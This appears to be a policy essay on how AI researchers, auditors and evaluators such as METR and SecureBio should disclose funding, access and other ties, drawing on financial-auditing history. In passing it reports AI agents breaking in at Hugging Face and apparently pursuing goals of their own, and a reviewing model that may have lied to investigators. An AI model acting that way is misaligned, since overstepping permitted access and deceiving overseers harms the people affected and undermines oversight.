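A form designed for grants and consulting fees can easily omit several other ties, including access to a benchmark. The statements below concern an invented AI developer, Larkfield.

| Tie | What authors might write | What would tell readers more |
|---|---|---|
| Free computing | We thank Larkfield for research credits. | Larkfield gave us computing credits worth $80,000, about 70% of what the project used. We have asked for more. |
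| Early access to a model | We tested the model before its release. | Larkfield gave us access for 12 days and could end it at any time. It did not change the model during our tests. |
| Shares | Dr Moss used to work at Larkfield. | Dr Moss left Larkfield in March and still owns shares worth more than $1 million. |
| Joint authorship | Two authors are Larkfield employees. | Two Larkfield employees chose the tests and ran them. Dr Moss repeated the analysis from the raw outputs. |
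| Expected job | Nothing | Ms Ortiz, who graded the answers, has accepted a job at Larkfield. |
| Confidentiality terms | Nothing | Larkfield could remove confidential details from this paper. It removed one paragraph, about its training data. |

Computing credits are easy to overlook because no money reaches the researchers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues include them in the disclosure statement for their study of social media research. They report that a centre to which two of them belong had received funding and Azure credits (time on Microsoft's cloud computers), and that Google and Meta had paid for accommodation at two conferences. Their statement is a good model, except that it omits the value of the credits, for which authors can use the list price. Because $80,000 of computing might be a convenience for one laboratory and the whole budget of another, authors should also state what share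 of the project depended on the credits.

When a company gives researchers early access, readers need to know what the company could change. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* reports that in Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the lead academics could recruit only people who had already worked with the company on Social Science One. During the study, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content users saw on its platforms. Journal reviewers did not know about these measures when they assessed the work. An AI company could similarly update a model during an outside test, so authors should name the version they tested and say whether it changed.

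If a researcher still owns shares in an AI company they used to work for, their disclosure needs to give the shares' value as well as the company's name. They may have no remaining loyalty to the company but still have most of their savings in its shares. The shares also matter in a study of a competitor's model, because a bad result for the competitor could raise their value. Authors who don't know the exact value can give a range.

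An author's affiliation shows who employs them, but not what they did in the study. When a company works with outside researchers, readers should also learn whether it had seen the results before inviting them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* warns that a company could analyse its data privately and propose a study with academics only if it liked what it found. The academics could follow their published plan exactly and still help the company publish selectively.

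Expected jobs are hard to disclose usefully because many young AI researchers would like to work for the companies they study, and readers would learn almost nothing from a declaration of that hope. An application, an interview or an offer is specific enough to declare.

Authors should disclose that a company had the right to remove material even if the company never used that right, because authors who know about it may leave out anything likely to cause trouble. If the company did remove something, they can usually say what the removed material was about without revealing the secret.

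### How often technology researchers leave ties out

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* reports that Meta's research website listed more than 1,000 people who had received its grants or fellowships. A search of a large publication database found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged money from the company. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts people and the second counts publications, and one grant may lead to many papers or none. It is more telling that in several articles the authors named a company as a funder and then declared no competing interests.

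The later study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49% of 295 social media articles had recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and also checked how many of the articles disclosed them. The researchers searched publication data and company announcements, and counted only ties within the journal's reporting period, which was three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

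About 145 articles had such a tie, but only about 59 (20% of the sample) disclosed any link to industry, even counting authors' affiliations and acknowledgements. Of the 227 articles whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Disclosure rates did not clearly improve over time.

Some of the omissions broke no rule. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call these ties "disclosable" to distinguish them from competing interests, and they counted a tie to one company even if the article was about another's platform. Someone who had once written a paper with a Microsoft employee might not have thought to declare it in a study of Twitter. However, the search also missed many ties. When the researchers compared public records with the CVs of academics who had edited some of the articles, they found that only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in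 the public records (95% credible interval 5% to 25%). The search also could not detect most shareholdings, consulting fees or unrestricted gifts.

Editors and reviewers had ties as well. Of the 80 academic editors, 34% had at least one. Editors with ties within the reporting period had handled 35% of the articles that had an academic editor, and none of those articles mentioned the editor's ties. Among the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, about 30% had recent ties, though they may have disclosed these to the journals privately. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the articles had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. This estimate is less certain than the other figures because it assumes anonymous reviewers resembled the named ones.

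These articles concern social media, so the same percentages may not apply to AI research. But three of the four companies are also major AI developers, and depending on a company for data is similar to depending on one for a model. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that authors without ties replace "no competing interests" with a more specific statement, such as that no social media company has funded, employed or worked with them. An AI researcher could say the same about AI developers and add that none had provided free computing or special access. Such a statement is harder to write carelessly than the usual one, and easier to check.

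### Conferences and preprints

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where journals' rules don't apply. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to declare the funding for their work and any related financial interests. The declaration appears only in the final paper, because reviewers read a version without the authors' names.

When review is anonymous, reviewers can't favour a famous company or punish an unpopular one. But they also can't look harder at choices that might have suited a sponsor, or notice that an author has left something out of a funding declaration. A conference could keep anonymous review and have someone else check a random sample of declarations between acceptance and publication.

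The FrontierMath paper first appeared as a preprint, which authors post online before review, and journalists and AI companies were discussing the benchmark within weeks. A conference disclosure rule that applies to the final paper comes too late for those readers, so authors should include the full funding statement in the first public version.

### The UN scientific panel on AI

Disclosure is also difficult for experts who assess other people's research. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* established a panel of 40 experts to report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Candidates had to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, but it says voluntary donations to the panel are to be public.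 According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on more detailed principles and did not specify how the panel would get its rules of procedure.

SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN pre umelú inteligenciu*, a Slovak news report, lists nominees to the UN's AI panel from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so some ties were obvious from the start. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in a press conference published by the United Nations that all members would serve independently of any government, company or institution. A member on Google's payroll still has a conflict of interest in the usual sense, though they may well not take instructions from the company. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that Ukraine raised a similar objection at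 the vote to appoint the members, accusing Russia's nominee of managing a leading state-owned bank.

The preliminary report of the UN Scientific Panel on AI listed its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund based on technology wealth. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticized the report for omitting how much each funder gave, whether any of it was in kind, what conditions applied, and any declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of improper influence. They also disclosed that Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

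In September, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the AI panel's first brief on a single topic, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The announcement described the panel as independent and said that the UN did not review or approve its findings. Four days later, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. Ahmed also reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest, which would mean accepting that the ties existed but not that they had changed the brief.

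The word "financed" leaves out details that determine how serious such a tie is. Suppose one donor provides 40% of the budget of a panel member's institute and owns $500 million of shares in Anthropic. Another gives the institute the same amount but has only made a charitable gift to OpenAI, and has nothing to gain from its success. The first donor has a much larger interest, but it is unclear which findings would serve it. A brief critical of OpenAI might help Anthropic as a competitor, or might harm both companies by encouraging stricter laws. The brief argued that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, which is bad publicity for more than one developer.

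Most existing rules, including the ICMJE form, would miss this kind of tie. The European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) bars members of the EU's scientific panel from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one, where this could affect their independence. This rule would probably exclude employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but not someone whose institute shares a donor with Anthropic.

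A suitable rule for the UN panel would require each member to publish their employer, their shares in AI companies, and any donor who provides a substantial part of their organisation's income. Members would also disclose any stake they know those donors hold in a company the panel assesses. If the alleged ties fit that description, readers would have seen them alongside the brief instead of in a newspaper four days later. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page would be a natural place for these disclosures. Its entry for the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio lists two research organisations that he founded or helps to lead, but not their funders.

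Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. They prefer publication, along with a committee that can stop a member from working on a particular subject. Members of the AI panel already had to disclose their conflicts to the UN, and publishing those disclosures would let outsiders object. The committee is still important because someone has to decide, for example, whether a member from Google DeepMind should help assess Google.

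### Money from foundations

Foundations, like companies, can want a particular result. A company usually prefers findings that its model is capable and safe. A foundation set up to prevent AI disasters may prefer alarming findings, and may stop funding researchers who keep producing reassuring ones. It has no profits at stake, but its staff may believe in their cause at least as strongly as a company's staff believe in its product.

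*How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) relays a report that OpenAI raised the issue of funding in journalism when it complained to NBC News about a reporter on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. One of the centre's funders was the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI and featured in the reporter's story. Readers had good reason to want to know this, and readers of the FrontierMath paper had at least as good a reason to want to know about OpenAI's funding, which the company's contract had kept out of the paper.

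Some research groups try to avoid suspicion by refusing company money. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says it accepts no corporate donations. Readers also need the names of its funders and some idea of what they hope to achieve. A foundation's money can also come from AI shares. A study funded by such a foundation would have no company sponsor to declare, but a finding that lowered the value of those shares would leave the foundation with less to spend.

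Authors can use the same wording for both kinds of money. If a foundation that campaigns for stricter AI laws pays for a survey, the authors should say so, and say whether it chose the questions, saw the results early or could stop publication. If they know that the foundation's main donor owns shares in an AI company, they should disclose that too.

Such ties can go unreported, as company ties can. In October 2026, UN Watch (2026) published a database of outside support for the UN's human rights experts, many of whom it strongly opposes. It identified about $88 million in support, much of it from foundations, and said the experts' annual disclosures had omitted $11.8 million, or about 13%. UN Watch has its own donors and cause, so its choice of targets deserves some suspicion. But it found the omissions by comparing the experts' disclosures with foundations' tax filings and grant records,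 and anyone with access to those records can repeat the comparison. The same method would work for AI research groups that receive money from US foundations.

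## Disclosing the ties of AI auditors and evaluators

An AI evaluator that takes no fee can still depend heavily on a developer, because only the developer can let it examine an unreleased model or how the company trains and monitors its models. A disclosure that covers only money would omit this dependence.

### What evaluators need besides fees

Developers choose who evaluates them, which worries experts quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Developers also set the timetable, and Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Large tests can use hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, which the developer may provide for free.

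An evaluator usually also needs permission to publish. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, but a detail about how a company trained its model can be both a trade secret and important evidence of a risk.

Few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that offends one of them may lose much of its future work. Evaluators also need the company's staff to talk to them openly. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them said they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, and the evaluators may never learn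 what they missed.

### The AEF-1 standard

Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum that covers the conditions of an evaluation as well as conflicts of interest. Speakers from METR, SecureBio, RAND and the research nonprofit Transluce took part in the group's launch. Evaluators thus wrote their own rules, and a developer has to follow them only if the evaluator is prepared to withdraw otherwise.

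SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies each part. On access, it asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will use, and another without safety filters, to see what the model could do if somebody got around them. It discloses which versions it received and anything it couldn't judge because its access was too limited.

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for other assessments. It discloses funding, or the lack of it, in every public report, and accepts no payment that depends on the results. Because SecureBio does not always refuse developers' money, readers have to check each report to see whether the developer paid.

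SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they can't have a result removed for making the model look bad. If SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions, since they can't judge that themselves without seeing it.

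SecureBio also has its own rules to address the problem with FrontierMath. It keeps some test problems entirely private, does not give companies the solutions to the others, and forbids them to train on any of its tests. To check for leaks, it regularly compares models' scores on the private problems with their scores on the rest.

### Four days with Astra

SecureBio's disclosure about OpenAI's Astra model shows how these questions can help. It states that SecureBio had the model for four business days instead of the agreed five. AEF-1 says an evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR reported that SecureBio also reduced the scope of its assessment.

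Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that evaluators have a 10% chance of finding on each day of testing. They would have a 34% chance of finding it within four days and an 88% chance within 20. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had the ability should still put the chance at about 40% if the evaluators found nothing in four days, and at about 11% if they found nothing in 20.

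With the fifth day that OpenAI had promised, it would have been 37%. By this calculation, the missing day mattered much less than the agreement to allow only five. A disclosure that gave only the time agreed and the time received would show a shortfall of one day. Readers also need the standard's figure of 20 days to see the larger shortfall of the other 15.

Developers often mention outside tests in the reports they publish with new models, but NPR notes that these reports can give little detail about how evaluators reached their results. A reader who learned only that outside experts had tested Astra could easily give their findings too much weight.

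### METR's money and its other ties

METR has stricter rules on funding than SecureBio. It relies on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it takes no donations from AI companies or frontier developers' employees, or at those employees' direction. As worded, this rule allows gifts from a developer's investors and former employees.

METR names many of its supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, but doesn't say how much each gave. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the date and amount of each donation of $70,000 or more, and often its purpose. For example, Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $2.74 million in March 2026 for a data centre tracker and $22.7 million that October for general support. Readers can use such a list to work out how much an organisation depends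 on any one donor.

METR also accepts free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models. These can be worth a lot, but they account for little of an evaluator's dependence on developers. In their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits. METR's *Updates* records $71 million in recent commitments, less than 1% of which would have paid for the credits.

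METR also needed access that it could not have bought. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data.

In return, they accepted considerable restrictions. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It let them quote only 30 snippets of the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had contained more than 100. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important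 to their conclusions.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues disclose a pressure that a funding statement would not cover. They knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their motive was partly public-spirited, since they wanted such investigations to continue, but it could still lead them to soften a report.

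The investigators also depended on OpenAI's technology for the analysis. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. Readers know this only because the report describes its methods in detail.

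A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, rather than METR, for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. METR had to choose between a restricted investigation and probably none, and it published the terms so readers could judge whether it chose well.

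METR's other ties are personal. In one report, it disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, founder of a British system safety consultancy, told NPR that people with enough expertise to do this work will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. An evaluation organisation can't practically end every friendship between its staff and developers, but it can keep someone off an assessment of their partner's employer.

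METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. But METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists its funding and its relationships with AI developers among the subjects it assigns to six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation. Outsiders therefore can't assume that the public list of ties is complete. This does not show that METR has hidden a conflict, and there may be good reasons for the confidentiality, such as donors who want privacy.

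### The dispute over Anthropic shares

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers admit embedded evaluators, and named METR as an example. Two days later, the writer Kevin Bass published a long post accusing METR of depending on Anthropic's success. The post drew nearly five million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

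Bass (2026) argued that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares now worth more than $7 billion into the Good Ventures Foundation, where they made up most of the portfolio. Bass added that the foundation pays for much of the work on AI safety, and that METR therefore cannot risk harming Anthropic. Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

Some of this is well supported. Protos cites *Forbes* reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake of no more than 0.8% of Anthropic into a nonprofit in early 2025. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought them no personal benefit.

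Another critic, Gyges (2026), gives the best account of how money might reach METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges reports that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Good Ventures is Coefficient Giving's founding partner, though the two are legally separate. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

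| Claim | What supports it | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation holds over $7 billion of Anthropic shares | Moskovitz's statement that a foundation holds them, and *Forbes*'s upper limit on the stake | The exact size of the stake |
| The shares are most of its portfolio | A tax filing showing $10.1 billion in total assets | The shares' part of the total, since the filing does not name Anthropic |
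| Money from the same donors reaches METR | Gyges's account of the RAND programme | That anyone meant the money for METR, or that it came from selling Anthropic shares |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | Free tokens and access | Any payment in cash, which METR denies |
| METR goes easy on Anthropic | The incentives above | Any effect on its findings |

A rough calculation suggests that METR depends on the shares less than Bass claims. The calculation assumes that the foundation's $10.1 billion included the Anthropic shares at *Forbes*'s 2025 estimate of $500 million, and that only their value has changed since. The shares would now make up about 45% of the foundation's assets. If the $10 million from RAND was part of the $71 million METR recently raised, it was about 14% of the total. If the shares became worthless and every grant fell in proportion, METR would lose about 6% of what it had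 raised. The true figure could be much higher if the same donors support METR in other ways, and METR's list of supporters does not settle the question because it omits amounts.

The shares may also affect people who receive no money from them. Gyges notes that several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These links don't establish what anyone at METR concluded about a model.

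Bass's theory is hard to disprove because it implies that Anthropic benefits from both reassuring and alarming reports. A reassuring report would help the company sell its models, and an alarming one would help it win favourable regulation. In a summary published in March 2026, METR said that a staff member had found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. This is some evidence of METR's independence, though Anthropic may have welcomed the chance to fix the weaknesses. Infobae found no evidence that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions.

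The payroll accusation is therefore unsupported, but the sources of METR's donors' wealth are still worth disclosing. METR could say how much of its income comes from donors with large holdings in companies it assesses, including income it knows came through intermediaries. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied to Bass that the shares had not literally gone to that organisation. The correction is fair, but anyone tracing indirect funding also needs to know where the donors hold their wealth.

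Gyges also makes two criticisms that do not depend on tracing donations. METR has told reporters that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, so METR can examine only a small part of what the company does. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators, work for a government that can punish the bank. California's legislature has passed a bill to certify independent evaluators, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, but no US law yet gives METR a right to keep its access.

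Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This seems like a good idea, because an outside reviewer could examine confidential funding agreements and personal relationships without publishing all of them.

### The evaluators' letter and Bak-Coleman's objection

In a November 2026 open letter on how embedded evaluators should work, the AI Evaluator Forum said that frontier AI companies should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of industry ties in social media research, doubted that the forum's own members met this condition.

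*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) mapped links among AI companies, wealthy donors, charities and the forum's 12 member organisations. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has put a lot of money into AI safety. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had worked at OpenAI, at a university centre funded by the movement and at one of the movement's large charities. METR and Transluce were also linked through a METR board member who had previously been a founding adviser to Transluce.

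Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if BP and Shell investors funded charities that then set up the organisations inspecting oil companies. The comparison is uncomfortable even if nobody has acted in bad faith, but it works better for money than for careers. A former OpenAI employee may still admire the company or may have left because they thought it reckless, and a line linking them to OpenAI on a map of ties looks the same in both cases. A useful disclosure would include when the person left and whether they still own shares.

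METR's policy tells staff to judge whether a conflict is serious by writing down the full details and asking whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks the whole network of ties might fail this test. But the test as quoted concerns staff who work on a particular assessment, so it might not cover a donor's shares or a board member's past.

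It also relies on insiders to predict how outsiders would react, and the evaluators' colleagues probably find these ties more normal than most readers would. The financial economists whom Barrios and colleagues surveyed were similarly forgiving of consulting fees in their own field. METR could ask a few people outside AI to read the details in confidence and answer the question themselves.

### Anthropic's three tiers

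On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices as embedded evaluators. They have company computers and much the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. Other evaluators get less access, under a three-tier system.

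| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations, with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. It can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. If METR objected, readers would know about the dispute but not who was right. This is a clear improvement on METR's terms with OpenAI, which let the company remove any non-public finding.

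SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Under its principles, developers may not remove results to hide unfavourable findings. But a developer that can block the whole review can hide those findings without removing any results. If Anthropic approved every favourable review and blocked half of the others, readers would get too favourable an impression even though every review was honest. SecureBio should therefore state in each review that Anthropic could have blocked it, and how many earlier reviews Anthropic has blocked.

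Moving up a tier could also become a reward. Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that newer partners start with less so that Anthropic can check their competence and their ability to keep secrets. These reasons are sensible, but an evaluator may suspect that a gentle review would help it move up. METR has less to gain this way but more to lose. According to Protos, the agreement with METR that Anthropic announced in September was for eight weeks, so METR would soon have needed the company's consent to continue.

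### Accenture's other business

Anthropic says its evaluators should be independent, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Yet Clubic points out that Anthropic is directly paying the consulting firm Accenture for the first phase of its work as an evaluator. Anthropic thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay instead, and Tech Policy Press has published a similar proposal for a fund that developers would finance jointly.

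The fee may be a smaller concern than the business Accenture already did with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on it. If Accenture's evaluators published a damaging report on Claude, their colleagues might find the model harder to sell.

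Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). If customers left Anthropic, Accenture might therefore recover some of the lost business by helping them switch to OpenAI. This weakens its reason to protect Anthropic but gives it a stake in how the two companies compare. A report that made all advanced AI look unsafe could hurt both partnerships.

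Accenture's disclosure should therefore give its income from evaluating Anthropic separately from its income from selling and installing Claude, and do the same for OpenAI. In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission introduced rules that made listed companies publish a similar breakdown of what they paid their auditors. Accenture should also say whether the evaluators' pay or promotion depends on the sales side. If the evaluators work for Faculty, the AI business that Accenture bought in 2026, readers need the figures for the whole group, since a subsidiary's accounts could leave out most of the sales work.

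### A model disclosure for an AI audit

The statement below is for a fictional evaluator that has audited a fictional developer, Larkfield. It is longer than a funding line but would fit on two pages at the front of a report.

| Field | What the auditor might write | What a reader can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | We checked whether Larkfield follows its published rules on testing for biological risks. We did not check its security. | Whether the conclusion covers the risk they care about |
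| Selection | Larkfield approached three auditors and chose us. It set the scope, and we added one question. | Whether Larkfield could pick a lenient auditor or avoid a weak spot |
| Fee | Larkfield paid us $600,000, about 15% of our income this year. No payment depended on our findings. | How much losing this client would hurt |
| In-kind support | Larkfield gave us free use of its models, worth $300,000 at list price, and desks for four people. | What the fee leaves out |
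| Other business | Our parent company earned $20 million last year from helping businesses install Larkfield's products. | What a critical report could cost the whole group |
| Donors | A foundation provides 30% of our income. Larkfield shares make up about a fifth of its assets. | Whether money tied to Larkfield reaches the auditor indirectly |
| Staff ties | One of our four auditors left Larkfield in 2025 and has sold her shares. A colleague whose husband works there took no part. | Whether anyone with a strong tie shaped the findings |
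| Access | We read the test records and interviewed 12 employees in private. Larkfield refused to show us two incident reports. | Which conclusions rest on evidence and which on Larkfield's word |
| Time | We asked for 20 working days, agreed on 15 and got 14. | How reassuring it is that the auditors found nothing |
| Publication | Larkfield could not block this report but could remove trade secrets. It removed two passages, one of which affects our conclusion on monitoring. | Whether missing material could change the conclusion |
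| Past and future work | This is our third audit of Larkfield. It blocked publication of the first, under an earlier contract. We are negotiating a fourth. | Whether the public has seen a fair sample, and whether the auditor has a reason to please |
| Checking | An accounting firm compared this statement with our contracts and accounts. | How far they must rely on the auditor's honesty |

Some of these entries make sense only together. The fee looks small beside the parent company's income from installing Larkfield's products, which is more than 30 times as much. Fourteen days may seem nearly adequate, but without two important incident reports, they may be less useful than ten days with them. A single overall rating such as "independent" or "low conflict" would therefore be a poor substitute for the separate answers.

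An auditor with nothing to report in a field should still fill it in, for example with "We received no free model use." Someone can check that statement, whereas a missing line may only mean that nobody thought of it. If an exact figure is confidential, a range is usually enough. Readers need to know whether Larkfield supplies 2% or 40% of the auditor's income, but the difference between 38% and 40% hardly matters.

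An auditor cannot complete some fields if the contract makes its terms secret, so the auditor should get permission to disclose them before signing. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the Hugging Face investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could remove almost anything else, but it could not hide its power to do so.

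## Bans, audit laws and other ways of paying auditors

Disclosing that an auditor depends on its client does not make the auditor less dependent. Financial regulators faced this problem long before anyone audited AI, and they tried disclosure first.

### How financial auditing moved from disclosure to bans

In June 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to stop accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. Several of the largest firms lobbied against the plan. The rule the SEC adopted in November restricted some services but relied mainly on making listed companies disclose what they paid their auditors.

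In spring 2001, the energy company Enron disclosed that it had paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its 2000 audit and $27 million for other work, so any investor could see that Andersen had a lot to lose. That February, Andersen's partners had discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive, but thought the fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Enron went bankrupt in December, after admitting that it had overstated several years' profits by nearly $600 million. In June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

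Enron paid Andersen $25 million a year for auditing, so Andersen had a reason to keep Enron as a client even without the consulting fees. Tech Policy Press blames the consulting fees, arguing that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, made many of the optional ties between auditors and their clients illegal. An audit firm can no longer keep a listed client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets or run its internal audit. The partner in charge must be replaced after five years. Each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, but a committee of outside directors now makes the choice and sets the fee, instead of the managers who prepared the accounts. The Act also created a board to inspect audit firms, funded by a levy that falls mostly on listed companies.

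Early studies that used the newly published fees reached different conclusions about whether consulting had biased audits. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that such fees did not make auditors less willing to warn that a struggling company might fail. A ban can be reasonable even on mixed evidence, because companies can easily buy consulting from a firm other than their auditor.

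### Credit ratings that the seller pays for

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, and rose to match them once S&P did too. The increase came in bonds where S&P could expect larger fees or where the issuer's credit was weaker.

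By the 2000s, any professional investor knew who paid for ratings, but investors still relied on them for complicated securities built from home loans. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

Sellers could also shop for a rating. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that AI audits could repeat this mistake. Shopping can produce misleading ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies has a 30% chance of overrating a weak bond, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one overrates it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so a seller who can see all three opinions and publish only the best will usually publish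 a mistaken one. Even if the chosen agency disclosed its fee in full, investors would not learn about the other two opinions.

In May 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind, so that sellers could not choose their own. The final law only required the SEC to study the problem, and the SEC never introduced such a system.

### A limit on dependence on one client

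The international ethics code for accountants limits how much of a firm's income can come from one client. If a listed company provides more than 15% of its audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell the people who oversee the company's accounts. It must also consider having an outside accountant review the second year's audit before signing it. If the share stays above 15% for five years, the firm must resign, unless there is a compelling public-interest reason for it to stay.

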